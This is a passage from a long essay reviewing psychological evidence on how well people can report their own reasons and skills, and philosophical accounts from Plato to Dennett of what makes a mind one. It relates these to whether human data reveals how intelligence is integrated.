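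Participants who missed the swap explained the choice they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as in ordinary rounds. Some praised features found only in the face they had rejected. Others gave their original reason, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, it persists when experimenters account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

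The trick shows that people can invent a reason without noticing, but it doesn't show how often they do. It may work mainly because people's memory is poor. A person who has looked at thirty faces and is holding the wrong one may no longer clearly remember the right one.

### When people do know their reasons

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students, but added a long interview after one of the three swapped choices. With the photograph face down, the interviewer helped the student recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what had happened first, what came next, and how the student had gone about choosing, but never asked "why", which invites theories. One student described keeping the first face in mind and laying it over the second "like a tracing". Students noticed 80% of the swaps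 after an interview, compared with 33% without one.

The guidance clearly helped the students remember which face they had chosen, but this doesn't show that they correctly described how they chose it. A student who has spent at least 17 minutes recalling a face will probably recognise that the photograph shows someone else, even if everything she said about her reasons was wrong. The interviewer also knew which photographs were the wrong ones. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the interviewer could hardly have influenced the result without describing the face, and others can check the transcripts for such descriptions.

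Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested the reasons themselves. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The standard theory says that people give each option a total value of

V = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

where aᵢ is how well the option does on attribute i and wᵢ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen has a value of 0.715, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 has a value of 0.555, so she takes the larger home. Many people use a shortcut instead, such as considering only one attribute, or counting every attribute they care about equally.

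The researchers calculated which weights and which method best fitted each person's choices, and compared them with what the person reported. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Between 35% and 47% of people named exactly the right method out of six, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded.

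Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers knew something that the observers didn't learn from the choices. The choosers' accuracy would have surprised most specialists. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the choosers' correlation for homes, their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher.

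These conditions favoured accurate reports, however, because the table listed every attribute and people were told in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers had no such list, and few people would have thought to include an item's position on the display table. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. The new result mainly contradicts their claim that even in such cases people know no more than an observer would.

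### The steps of a skill

Reports about skills tend to fail by leaving things out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The three surgeons explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of the 26 essential steps, and mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the important decisions, such as how hard a surgeon can safely push.

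*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that three experts teaching an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck left out, on average, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, trauma surgeons who described another operation without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

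Sullivan and colleagues compiled the list of steps by interviewing the same three surgeons about the videos, so the surgeons could supply the missing steps once somebody asked the right questions. This suggests that the gaps have a different cause from the one Sullivan and colleagues give, which is that practice makes a skill automatic and experts "literally lost access" to what they do. Some items, like checking that the equipment works, may have seemed too obvious to mention. In the 2014 study, questioning raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%. The experts may really have been unable to describe some of the remaining third.

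This matters for the argument about human data because most textbooks and manuals come from experts whom nobody questioned in this way. Ordinary writing therefore probably contains much less about how to do things than people can say. An AI company could recover part of the difference by paying for interviews, but they are laborious. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise.

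The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no interview could recover all of it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He had earlier given the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into a curve whenever the bicycle starts to fall. For a steady turn, the radius of the curve must be

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At twice the speed it has to be four times as large. Cyclists obey this rule without having heard of it, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

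Polanyi also believed that people join the parts of such knowledge into a whole, a process he called "tacit integration", and that attending directly to the parts disrupts it. When people recognise a friend, they rely on the eyes, nose and mouth but attend to the whole face. A pianist relies on her fingers while attending to the music, and if she attends to her fingers instead, she may have to stop. If he was right, people would find it hard to describe how their abilities join, because the attempt would interfere with the joining.

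But outsiders can sometimes work out tacit knowledge. Physicists can derive the rule cyclists follow to keep their balance without asking any cyclists. Grammar is a better comparison for AI because text contains evidence of it, and it shows that a principle nobody can report can still be easy to infer from human data. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball", though most have never noticed the rule. Linguists worked it out from people's speech, and language models learned to follow it from text.

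### Thinking aloud

Psychologists who want reliable reports need to know which parts of thinking people can describe. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, the small store of information that a person is using at the moment. They distinguish three levels of report:

- At the first level, people say aloud what is already in words, such as the digits in a sum they are doing in their heads.
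- At the second, they put something like a mental image into words.
- At the third, they have to select, explain or infer, for example when an experimenter asks for their motives.

Reports at the first two levels should be accurate and should hardly affect people's thinking. The third level makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they think. It also encourages guessing, especially when the question comes long after the event or covers many trials at once. Ericsson and Simon use this to explain the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected. A shopper who never attended to the position of the stockings has no memory of its influence, so she has to infer an answer when asked about it.

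Experimenters can also check reports against behaviour. Ericsson and two colleagues described a student who practised memorising random digits for over 230 hours and increased the number he could recall from 7 to 79. The student, a keen runner, said he remembered groups of digits as running times. To test this, the researchers gave him sequences that made no sense as times. His performance fell almost to where it had started, so his account of his method was evidently right.

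Thinking aloud has limits even under good conditions. It can make people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles whose answer comes suddenly, which suggests that much of the thinking in such tasks isn't verbal. Practised skills are also hard to report, because as a process becomes automatic it leaves fewer intermediate results to notice. Ericsson and Simon's theory therefore predicts that people can describe how they combine abilities only when they do it slowly and deliberately. Someone planning a holiday might say, "The train gets in at six, so we'd miss the ferry," but she usually couldn't report how the ferry came to mind.

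### Whether anyone has tested the joining

None of these experiments directly tests whether people can describe how their abilities join together. The study by Morris and colleagues comes closest, because its weights describe how several considerations combine into one choice. But every consideration was presented in the same table and format, so nobody had to connect different kinds of information, such as a map and a memory. The weights also measure only how much each consideration counted, not how it came to be considered.

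The detergent and cord experiments address that missing part. In both, something people had recently seen prompted a new thought, but they were bad at reporting the connection. Together with the results on homes and films, this suggests that people can often tell how much a consideration mattered once they had it in mind, but seldom what brought it to mind. In Fodor's example of the householder with the sour milk, the difficult part was bringing the consideration to mind. The comparison between the experiments is rough, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

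A direct test would need a case in which scientists already know how two abilities combine, and sight and touch might be suitable. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. As the experimenters made the picture blurrier, people relied more on touch, by roughly the amount that would make their estimates most precise. Researchers could ask participants how much they had relied on each sense, then compare their answers with the measured weights and with observers' guesses. They could then test harder combinations, such as using a map and keeping a promise.

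Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people would find it hard to report how their abilities form one self. These explanations lead to different predictions, and more than one could be true.

### No pathway to speech

The simplest explanation is that the brain circuits that combine information send their results to the parts that produce speech, but no record of how they got them. Perception seems to work like this. People see how far away a tree is without knowing that they used converging lines to judge it. Memory may work this way too. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they found it, they can only say that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson quote several psychologists of the 1960s and 1970s who extended this idea to thinking in general, and point out that none had cited evidence for the extension.

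If the speaking part of the brain has no pathway to the processes that join a person's abilities into one self, then encouragement, practice and patient interviewing shouldn't help people describe those processes, and people should know no more about them than an observer does. An injury that cuts off the speaking part from another part of the brain should also leave people unable to report things they could report before. Consistent with this, split-brain patients invent reasons for actions that their speaking half didn't start.

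The main objection is that if the pathway were missing, we would expect people to be silent when asked for their reasons, but they answer fluently and are often right. Someone who can't explain how she judged a distance says so, whereas the people in the choice-blindness experiment gave reasons. A missing pathway doesn't explain where their answers came from.

Adding a pathway might not help much either. Minsky pointed to biofeedback devices, which turn signals from the nerves or muscles into sounds or pictures. People can use them to regain control of an injured limb, but they don't come to understand how the limb's circuits work. He thought people who could clearly see their own brain's trillions of connections would be just as baffled as scientists with microscopes are.

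### A simplified self-model

Minsky proposed instead that people know themselves through a self-model, a mind's simplified representation of itself. He compared it to the icons on a computer screen, which show what a program is for but not how it works. To turn left while walking, for example, people first tip their bodies and begin to fall towards the inside of the turn, then catch themselves on the next step. Hardly anyone knows this, because people only need to think "go that way". In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) adds that people switch between many partial models of themselves, such as one for work and another for friends. He thought the idea of a single Self was useful partly because it stops people from asking how their minds work, since a Self that simply remembers and decides seems to leave nothing to explain.

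The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain needs a model of its own attention in order to control it, much as a general uses a map with toy soldiers to control an army. The model leaves out nerve cells and signals and represents attention as a nonphysical grasp of things, which people report as awareness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Being No One* (2003), argues that people can't recognize the brain's model of the self as a model, and so take themselves to be in direct contact with a self. Whether a self exists beyond the model is a separate philosophical question.

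Steven Byrnes made a similar proposal in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of essays from 2024. He argues that the cortex learns to predict whatever it receives, including its own thoughts. The model only has to predict well, so it can be quite wrong about the mechanism, just as people could predict sunrises while believing that the sun went round the earth. In his view, most people's model includes an inner agent that causes thoughts and decisions. He also discusses reports from experienced meditators, people in trances and people who hear voices, which suggest that they have learned different models. Byrnes argues elsewhere that intelligence has a simple core, so he accepts versions of both main ideas in the argument against human data, but he doesn't combine them into that argument.

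Self-model theories explain confident mistakes better than a missing pathway does, because a person who consults a simplified model gets an answer that seems complete. The theories also predict that people will know most about what helps them control themselves. That fits the results on homes, since someone who knows how much she cares about traffic can give an estate agent useful instructions, while knowing how an item's position on a table affects her choice would rarely help her. Minsky noted that someone with an injured leg may think about how walking works for the first time, so self-knowledge should improve when a skill breaks down.

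The weakness of these theories is that theorists rarely specify in advance what the model leaves out. They can then explain a correct report as an accurate part of the model and an incorrect one as a simplification, so nearly any result fits. Graziano does try to specify the model beforehand for attention.

### Reading one's own mind from the outside

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, thinks that people learn their own thoughts in much the same way as they learn other people's. Under his interpretive sensory-access theory, people use a single mental faculty, which evolved for understanding others, to infer thoughts from what a person says and does. When they apply it to themselves, they have more evidence, including inner speech and mental images. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), this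 extra sensory evidence is the only difference, and the process of interpretation is the same.

Much of Carruthers's argument, as Peters (2017) presents it, rests on experiments in which people misread themselves. In one, people who nodded while listening to a message became more confident in their thoughts about it, apparently because they took the nodding as a sign of agreement. They didn't notice that they were interpreting themselves. Since people can feel that they know their own minds directly even when they are only interpreting, that feeling is not evidence of direct knowledge.

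On this theory, the joining would be hard to report because it has no sound or appearance. The walker might hear herself think "I promised to ring him" and then find that she had turned round. She would use her mind-reading faculty to infer a plausible link between the two, as she would for a stranger. The theory predicts that people will make the same kinds of mistake about themselves as about others, and that those who struggle to understand other people will also struggle to understand themselves.

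The greatest difficulty for Carruthers is that people know their own weights better than observers who have seen all the same choices. He can reply that the choosers also heard their own inner remarks, such as "not another tiny kitchen". Researchers could test this reply by having people repeat a meaningless word aloud while choosing, which makes inner speech difficult, or by giving observers a recording of the chooser thinking aloud. If the chooser's advantage disappeared in both cases, that would be good evidence for Carruthers. If it survived, he could still appeal to mental images or bodily feelings, but each such appeal would make his theory less plausible.

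### Speech is slow and serial

A person might also have some access to how her abilities combine but be unable to put it into words. Speech delivers one word at a time, while the brain does many things at once. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages found that speakers convey about 39 bits of information per second. A human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, according to a 2006 estimate, so conveying one second of that signal in speech would take about three days.

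If this is the obstacle, people should be able to report more when they have more time or a better means of expression. The evidence partly supports this. Petitmengin and colleagues' guided interviews produced about 2,900 words per choice, compared with about 200 without them, and the extra words mostly described how the students had looked and compared. Questioning also helped the surgeons. Morris and colleagues got their accurate reports by having people mark a scale for each attribute, which is much easier than describing nine weights in words.

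Slow speech explains why people's reports are incomplete, but not why they are false. The shoppers had plenty of time to say "it was the last one I looked at". Slow speech is also a poor explanation if abilities form one self by a simple principle, because a simple principle should be short enough to say aloud. A 280-bit hint, which could in theory make a hopeless search for the right program practical, would take about seven seconds to say, and Karpathy's 200-line program for training a small language model would take about half an hour.

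A mind has no room for a full description of itself, but it has plenty of room for a short principle. So if a short principle joins a person's abilities, neither limited space nor the speed of speech prevents her from stating it. She may still be unable to state it because no pathway connects it to the parts of the mind that produce speech. Another possibility is that her self-model, the mind's representation of itself, mainly represents what changes from moment to moment, such as moods, plans and commitments, because only those help her predict what she will do. She would not notice a principle that worked the same way in every thought, because its effects would never vary.

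## Philosophical accounts of what makes a mind one

The unity of mind is whatever makes many mental states and abilities belong to one mind. Philosophers were arguing about it long before psychologists began testing what people can report. René Descartes thought introspection showed him that his mind was one. David Hume tried the same method and found nothing that held his thoughts together. Immanuel Kant relied on argument instead, asking what a mind must do to think at all.

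### Five kinds of unity

The walker in the hills has a unified mind in at least five ways:

- At any moment her experience is one. She sees the ridge while she feels the wind and hears her boots on the stones.
- Her experience also hangs together over time. When a bird sings three notes, she hears a phrase and not three unrelated sounds.
- Her beliefs work together when she reasons. "The ridge takes three more hours" and "I promised to phone at six" can both contribute to one conclusion.
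- She acts as one. Her eyes, legs and plans all serve the decision to turn back.
- She takes all of this to belong to a single self, which she calls "I".

Unity of experience and unity of reasoning and action can exist separately. A man who has promised to be in both Leeds and London at noon tomorrow has failed to connect two of his beliefs, but his experience may still be unified. A good committee can reason and act as one, but presumably has no experience of its own. Integrating abilities is mainly a matter of reasoning and action, so a theory could explain why experience is unified without explaining how abilities are integrated.

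The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes ten kinds of unity for conscious states alone, and mentions three more. One of the ten concerns single objects. When someone looks at a red square and a blue circle, different parts of her visual system may represent colour and shape, but she has to match each colour with the right shape. Bayne and Chalmers point out in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003) that this raises two problems. One is how the brain combines the information so that she can report a red square and not a blue one. The other is why she experiences the redness and the squareness together. Someone could solve the first problem without making any progress on the second. The dispute over whether intelligence is simple mostly concerns problems of the first sort.

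### Plato's parts and Descartes's indivisible mind

In the fourth book of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that the soul has parts. His premise is that one thing can't act in opposite ways in the same part of itself, towards the same object, at the same time. An archer can push a bow away and pull it closer at once because one hand pushes and the other pulls. When a thirsty man refuses to drink, his thirst can't be what holds him back, because thirst is only a desire for drink. Something else in his soul must be doing so, and Plato identifies it as reason.

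Plato adds a third part of the soul, spirit, which is the source of anger. His example is Leontius, who noticed corpses at a place of execution and wanted to look at them, but was also disgusted. Leontius covered his face, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and cursed his own eyes. He was angry with his desire, so Plato concludes that anger and desire belong to different parts. Plato also separates anger from reason, because small children are full of anger before they can reason.

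The rule about opposites doesn't fully support this conclusion. It forbids one thing from acting in two opposite ways, but one thing can be under two opposite pressures. A boat may have the wind behind it and the current against it and still move in one direction as one boat. Thirst and caution could likewise both press on an undivided soul. If conflict does prove that the soul has parts, it also proves that there are more than three. A thirsty man may be put off by the smell of the water, and since thirst and disgust are both bodily reactions, Plato would have to split the appetites as well. Enough conflicts of this kind would give him something like Minsky's society of agents.

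In Plato's account, the soul has to achieve unity. Its three parts must agree that reason should rule, and education in music and gymnastics helps bring them into harmony. A person could therefore say briefly what joins her abilities, namely that reason ought to rule. But each part has to understand and accept this, so each is already a small mind with its own beliefs. Because the theory explains one mind by assuming three, it is open to Minsky's complaint about the man hidden in the chess machine.

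Descartes thought that the body is what fights against reason, so he could explain inner struggles without dividing the soul. In his *Sixth Meditation* (1641), he argues that the mind has no parts. He can divide any physical object in his thoughts, but when he considers himself purely as a thinking thing, he is "unable to distinguish any parts". If he lost a foot, he would lose nothing from his mind. Willing, understanding and perceiving aren't parts either, because the same mind does all three. He concludes that the mind is completely different from the body.

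Descartes's argument also assumes that if his mind had parts, he would notice them. Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only if the search would probably have found it. A patch of yellow on a computer screen looks as simple as Descartes's mind seemed to him, but under a magnifying glass it turns out to be red and green dots. The experiments on self-report suggest that people often miss what led to their own choices, so they could easily miss the parts of their own minds too.

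A single subject can have parts, so the mind could have parts even if, as Descartes argued, the same mind wills and perceives. One company buys, sells and hires, and it consists of hundreds of people. Losing a foot, Descartes's other example, is the wrong test because it isn't the loss of a mental ability. A blind woman who had strokes could no longer read Braille but kept other abilities, including a normal sense of touch.

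In a synopsis of the *Meditations* included in *Life and Consciousness*, a set of seminar readings from Evergreen State College, Descartes also makes the stronger claim that we can't even conceive of half a mind. This may be true, but it has more to do with our concept of a mind than with what minds consist of. Half a knot is also hard to conceive of, although a knot is only an arrangement of rope, and rope has parts.

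Some of Descartes's first readers asked how attending closely to their own thinking could assure them that it was not a motion in the body. He answered in *Objections VI and Replies* that the idea of thought is quite different from the idea of motion, so anyone who has both must understand them as different things. But people can have two very different ideas of one thing. They had an idea of heat long before physicists discovered that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules.

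If Descartes were right, the walker could not describe how the parts of her mind join together, because her mind would have no parts. His is the only account considered here that rules out a mind made of many mechanisms, though he set no limit on mechanisms in the body.

### Hume's missing connection

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that a person is a bundle of perceptions, his word for sensations, feelings and thoughts. In the *Appendix* he added a year later, he repeated that whenever he looked for his self, he found only perceptions. He asked the reader to imagine a mind simpler than an oyster's, with a single perception such as hunger. The reader will find only the hunger in this mind, not a self. Adding more perceptions would not produce a self either, so Hume concluded that the self must consist of the perceptions together.

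In the *Treatise*, Hume used resemblance and causation to explain what unites the bundle of perceptions that makes up a mind. A memory resembles the experience it came from, and one thought causes another. He compared the mind to a republic, which remains the same republic while its citizens and even its laws change.

By the time he wrote the *Appendix*, Hume no longer believed that this was enough. "All my hopes vanish", he wrote, when he tried to explain what unites our perceptions. He could neither give up nor reconcile two principles, that every perception is a separate thing that could exist alone and that the mind never perceives a real connection between separate things. These principles don't contradict each other unless we add that a mind is a real whole. Separate things form a whole only if something connects them, and Hume had concluded that no one can discover such a connection.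 The problem would be solved if perceptions belonged to some simple underlying thing, or if the mind did perceive a real connection between them. He could not believe either, and pleaded "the privilege of a sceptic".

Scholars still disagree about what worried Hume. *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* argues that he had realised that links of association are too weak to justify his idea of the mind. For example, if two friends are listening to the same song and one of them has toothache, her experience of the song resembles her friend's experience of it far more than it resembles her own toothache. If she groans, her pain also causes a perception in her friend. Resemblance and causation therefore connect perceptions in different minds as well as within one, so Hume needs something else to explain why there are two bundles of perceptions and not one.

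Hume's doubt about the self gives weaker support than it first seems to the claim that people can't describe how their abilities form one self, because he had the same doubt about physical causes. He thought that nobody perceives a real connection between one billiard ball hitting another and the second ball moving, yet physicists have still stated the laws of collisions. Someone might likewise state the laws by which one thought leads to another without ever perceiving a bond between them. Hume proposed such laws himself, holding that ideas follow one another by resemblance, by closeness in time or place, and by cause and effect.

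So he believed that a few simple principles join thoughts, and he could write them down, but he also believed that he could not find what makes those thoughts one mind. The argument against relying on human data holds only if people cannot state the principles. It isn't enough that they fail to perceive a bond between their thoughts.

### Kant's "I think"

Kant argues in the *Transcendental Deduction of the Pure Concepts of the Understanding* that the senses supply many separate representations but never combine them. The mind has to combine them itself, in an act he calls synthesis. To know a line, for example, a person has to draw it in thought and hold on to the earlier parts while adding the later ones.

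Kant also held that a person must be able to put "I think" in front of any of her representations, though she needn't do so. A representation that she could never think of as hers would be nothing to her. If she could not unite her representations in one consciousness, she would have "as many-coloured and diverse a self" as she has representations.

This gives Kant an answer to the idea that association is enough. Association can produce the thought "When I lift this stone, I feel a weight", but not the judgement "The stone is heavy", which means that the heaviness belongs to the stone whoever lifts it. To make that judgement, a person has to bring the stone and the weight together under a rule. Kant lists twelve such rules, called categories, including cause and effect, and a thing and its properties. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he criticises Aristotle for collecting ten categories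 as he came across them, and claims to derive his own complete list from a single source, the forms that judgements can take.

Kant can reasonably be called an early defender of the view that thought rests on a few general principles. Many later philosophers have doubted that his list of them is complete or that he succeeded in deriving it. The list is also too abstract to guide the building of a mind, since an engineer who knew that a mind must apply the concept of cause would still have to work out how to make it do so.

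Kant did not expect people to notice synthesis, the process that combines their thoughts. He calls it a "blind but indispensable function of the soul", of which "we are scarcely ever conscious". But elsewhere he writes that a person can know herself as the same throughout her experiences only if she is conscious of the synthesis. The two remarks are consistent if she is aware that her thoughts belong together but not of the process that combined them. On this interpretation, she could not observe that process, but a philosopher could work out its principles by asking what any judgement requires. If the philosopher succeeded, human writing would contain those principles, even though nobody had found them by introspection.

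The detergent experiment illustrates a gap in this account. The students could have put "I think" in front of both the words they had memorised and the answer "Tide", but they didn't know that the words had led to the answer. A person can therefore own two thoughts without knowing how they are related.

Kant denied that the unity of consciousness reveals what a mind is made of. Earlier philosophers had argued that if several people each think one word of a verse, nobody thinks the whole verse, so a mind that can think the whole verse must have no parts. Kant replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that unified consciousness would be no more mysterious in a system of components acting together than in something without parts. In *The Paralogisms of Pure Reason* he treats "I think" as the form that every judgement shares. The "I" looks simple because it carries no information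 about the thinker, who may still have many parts. His account is therefore compatible with any number of mechanisms, provided that they can work together on one judgement.

### One total experience, or only one

Recent philosophers have mostly focused on experience at a single moment. Bayne and Chalmers call two experiences phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both together. When someone sees a book and has a pain in her shoulder, there is something it is like to see the book, something it is like to feel the pain, and something it is like to do both at once. The last experience subsumes the other two, meaning that it includes what each of them is like. Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible that everyone necessarily has one total experience at any moment that subsumes all the others.

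This is a substantive claim, even if it may sound trivial. Anyone who has two experiences has both of them, but it doesn't follow that having both is itself an experience. The philosopher Susan Hurley took seriously the possibility that a person's experiences could be only partly unified. For example, a mood could be unified with each of two sights that were not unified with each other.

Bayne and Chalmers contrast phenomenal unity with access unity, which two mental states have when a person can report and use their contents together. Access unity fails even in healthy people. In 1960 George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. After the letters disappeared, a tone told them which row to report, and they got 3.3 of its four letters right on average. Since they couldn't have known in advance which row to remember, they must briefly have had access to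 about ten of the twelve letters. When Sperling asked for all twelve, they managed only 4.5, so they could report most of any one row but not most of all three together. Bayne and Chalmers suggest that the information has to pass through a bottleneck, though they accept that reporting might instead destroy what people had access to.

A person's experience could therefore be unified even if she couldn't report all of it at once. This could explain why the walker's description is incomplete, but it isn't evidence that she experiences the process that joins her perceptions. She can truthfully say that she saw the ridge and felt the wind together, but a listener couldn't learn from this how the two were joined.

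Bayne and Chalmers allow unified experiences to come from many areas or mechanisms of the brain, as long as these together produce one total experience. According to Closer to Truth's *Bayne's Unified Multidimensional Consciousness*, Bayne treats unity as something any theory of consciousness has to explain, not as the mechanism that produces consciousness.

Critics have questioned whether there is a single experience that includes everything else a person is experiencing. Christopher Hill reported that however hard he tried, he couldn't find one. Bayne replied that people can. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives three reasons to be cautious about settling this by introspection: introspection may have a bottleneck of its own, it may be unable to detect disunity, and it may unify experiences that were separate until the person attended to them.

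*On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that the thesis is vague until someone defines "subject", and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. If a subject is whatever has one total experience, then each subject has one by definition. Bayne answers that the subject is a biological organism, which makes the thesis informative but also easier to refute, since a single unusual patient might be a counterexample.

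Hill's own proposal, from 2018, resembles the many-mechanisms view of intelligence. He argues that "unity" covers several relations, such as being open to introspection together, being available for report together and competing for the same attention, which resemble one another but have no common nature. If he is right, people looking for the one thing that joins experiences will never find it. But he argues mainly against particular theories of a single relation, and someone may yet produce a better one.

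Michael Tye thinks a person has only one experience at a time, so it is a mistake to look for what joins separate experiences together. Someone who sees a book, feels a pain and hears birdsong has a single experience whose content includes all three. On his account an experience lasts from one period of unconsciousness to the next, which would also explain unity over time. Someone who sleeps soundly without dreaming therefore has about one experience a day.

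William James had defended a similar view of single moments in 1890. He imagined twelve men standing together, each given one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, none of them will be conscious of the whole sentence. The example shows that putting thinkers side by side doesn't combine their thoughts. It doesn't settle whether one thinker's experience can have parts, because James's men are twelve subjects, whereas the experiences in dispute all belong to one.

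Tye adds an argument from infinite regress. Suppose a relation joins several experiences and affects what it is like to have them. Then the relation must itself be an experience, so a second relation must join it to the others, and so on without end. The best reply is that being joined is a way of having experiences, not an additional experience. Similarly, two notes sound different when a pianist plays them together rather than one after the other, but playing them together doesn't add a third note.

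If Tye is right, the walker can't describe how her experiences were joined because they were never separate. Her abilities may still have been separate. The single experience Tye describes could have complicated causes, just as a camera needs a lens, a sensor and software to take a single photograph.

### Unity that comes from acting

The walker made her promise some time before she reached the ridge, so the decision to keep it depends on unity over time. Derek Parfit argued that this unity consists only of physical and psychological continuity, such as memories, intentions and traits that carry over from one day to the next. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he argued that these links come in degrees, and that a past promise binds a person less when they are weak. A promise the walker made this morning would bind her fully, but one she made forty years ago might be more like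 somebody else's.

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She then asks what makes anyone a single person even at one moment, and answers that people have to act and each has only one body to act with. If the two halves of a brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to the limbs, the body would try to do two things at once, and neither half would get what it wanted. The halves therefore have to settle on one course of action, whatever they are made of.

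The second part of Korsgaard's answer concerns how choosing seems to the person who chooses. Someone who is deliberating looks for reasons rather than waiting to see which desire wins, and in doing so she treats some principle, such as keeping her word, as expressing who she is. Most actions also take time, so she can't decide to phone at six without treating the person who will be there at six as herself. Korsgaard concludes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual order of explanation.

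She compares the mind to a state. People who share a territory and a history become a state only when they adopt a way of making decisions and settling conflicts. This suggests how intelligence could be both simple and complicated. A country with millions of citizens in very different jobs may have a constitution of a few pages. Similarly, a mind might consist of many mechanisms governed by one short rule for deciding between them.

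Korsgaard also writes that the integration of our activities "is not something we are ordinarily aware of". An animal stalking its prey knows, in a practical sense, what it is doing, but it attends to the smell and the bending grass and not to its own skill. A person can likewise do something consciously without being conscious of how she does it, but she can usually state the principles on which she chooses. On this account, the walker could explain that she keeps her promises, but not how her memory, eyes and legs work together. This roughly fits the experiments on choosing homes, in which people knew how much each consideration mattered to them.

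But the need to act together doesn't explain how the parts manage to do it. Everyone in a leaking boat needs to row in the same direction, but they may still fail. Korsgaard leaves the causes to neurologists and says only that the parts must communicate in some way. Complete paralysis is also a difficult case for her, since a person who can't move at all still seems to have one mind. She could reply that thinking and paying attention are activities too, but they don't need a shared set of limbs, so the reply weakens the argument from having one body.

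In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to reason from a single point of view, which means taking everything one believes and wants into account before deciding what to do. Her account doesn't depend on the body, so a group of human beings who fully shared this commitment could be one person, and one human being could contain several. Rovane requires only the commitment, so people with a few inconsistent beliefs still qualify. On this account, people can state what unifies them and even choose it. But they also face the problem that worried Fodor, because a commitment to consider every belief doesn't supply a method for finding the relevant ones.

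### The self as a useful fiction

Daniel Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, argues that the self is an abstraction, like a centre of gravity. A hammer's centre of gravity is a point near its head, but nothing special exists there, and a ring's is in the empty space in the middle. Anyone who wants to know whether an object will tip over can still consider this one point instead of billions of atoms. Similarly, people make sense of someone's complicated behaviour by treating it as the work of one central character.

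In *Artifactual selves* (2016), Dennett compares the self to the Equator and to dollars, which aren't made of any material but aren't mistakes either, so he doesn't mean that the self is an illusion. People also need this abstraction to understand themselves. Notes by the Self-Modelling Group (2024), a reading group, quote his remark that interpreting oneself is "at least as difficult" as interpreting others. This agrees with Carruthers's theory that people learn about their own thoughts by interpretation.

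Dennett compares the self to a center of gravity and identifies it with the central character in the stories people tell about themselves. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) thinks the comparison is good but poorly used, and argues that the self should be an abstraction from a person's whole psychology. The choice-blindness experiment shows why the difference matters. A man who defends the wrong photograph is, in his own story, someone who preferred that face, but his earlier choice is evidence that he preferred the other. A conjuring trick can change the self if it depends on his story, whereas if it depends on his whole psychology, he can be wrong about himself.

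Thomas Metzinger goes further than Dennett and denies that selves exist. In his view, there are only organisms that mistake their self-models for selves. Critics might object that there must be a self to make this mistake, but Metzinger can answer that the organism makes it. An organism could misrepresent itself without an inner self that believes the error, just as a car's navigation system can have the wrong position for the car without a small driver inside the system who believes it.

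Both Dennett and Metzinger can accept any number of mechanisms, and both can explain why people so readily describe a single self while knowing little about the mechanisms underneath. Their theories explain much less about how those mechanisms are joined. A hammer's centre of gravity predicts where it will balance, but the hammer has one as a single object only because a wedge or glue already holds its head to its handle. Similarly, the walker can tell a consistent story about herself partly because her memory and her decisions already influence one another. Dennett could reply that the story also helps to produce this influence, since someone who thinks of herself as keeping her word will try harder to remember her promises. That is plausible for promises, but it can't explain how she matches colours with shapes, which monkeys and babies also do without telling stories.

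## What split brains and other experiments show about how abilities are joined

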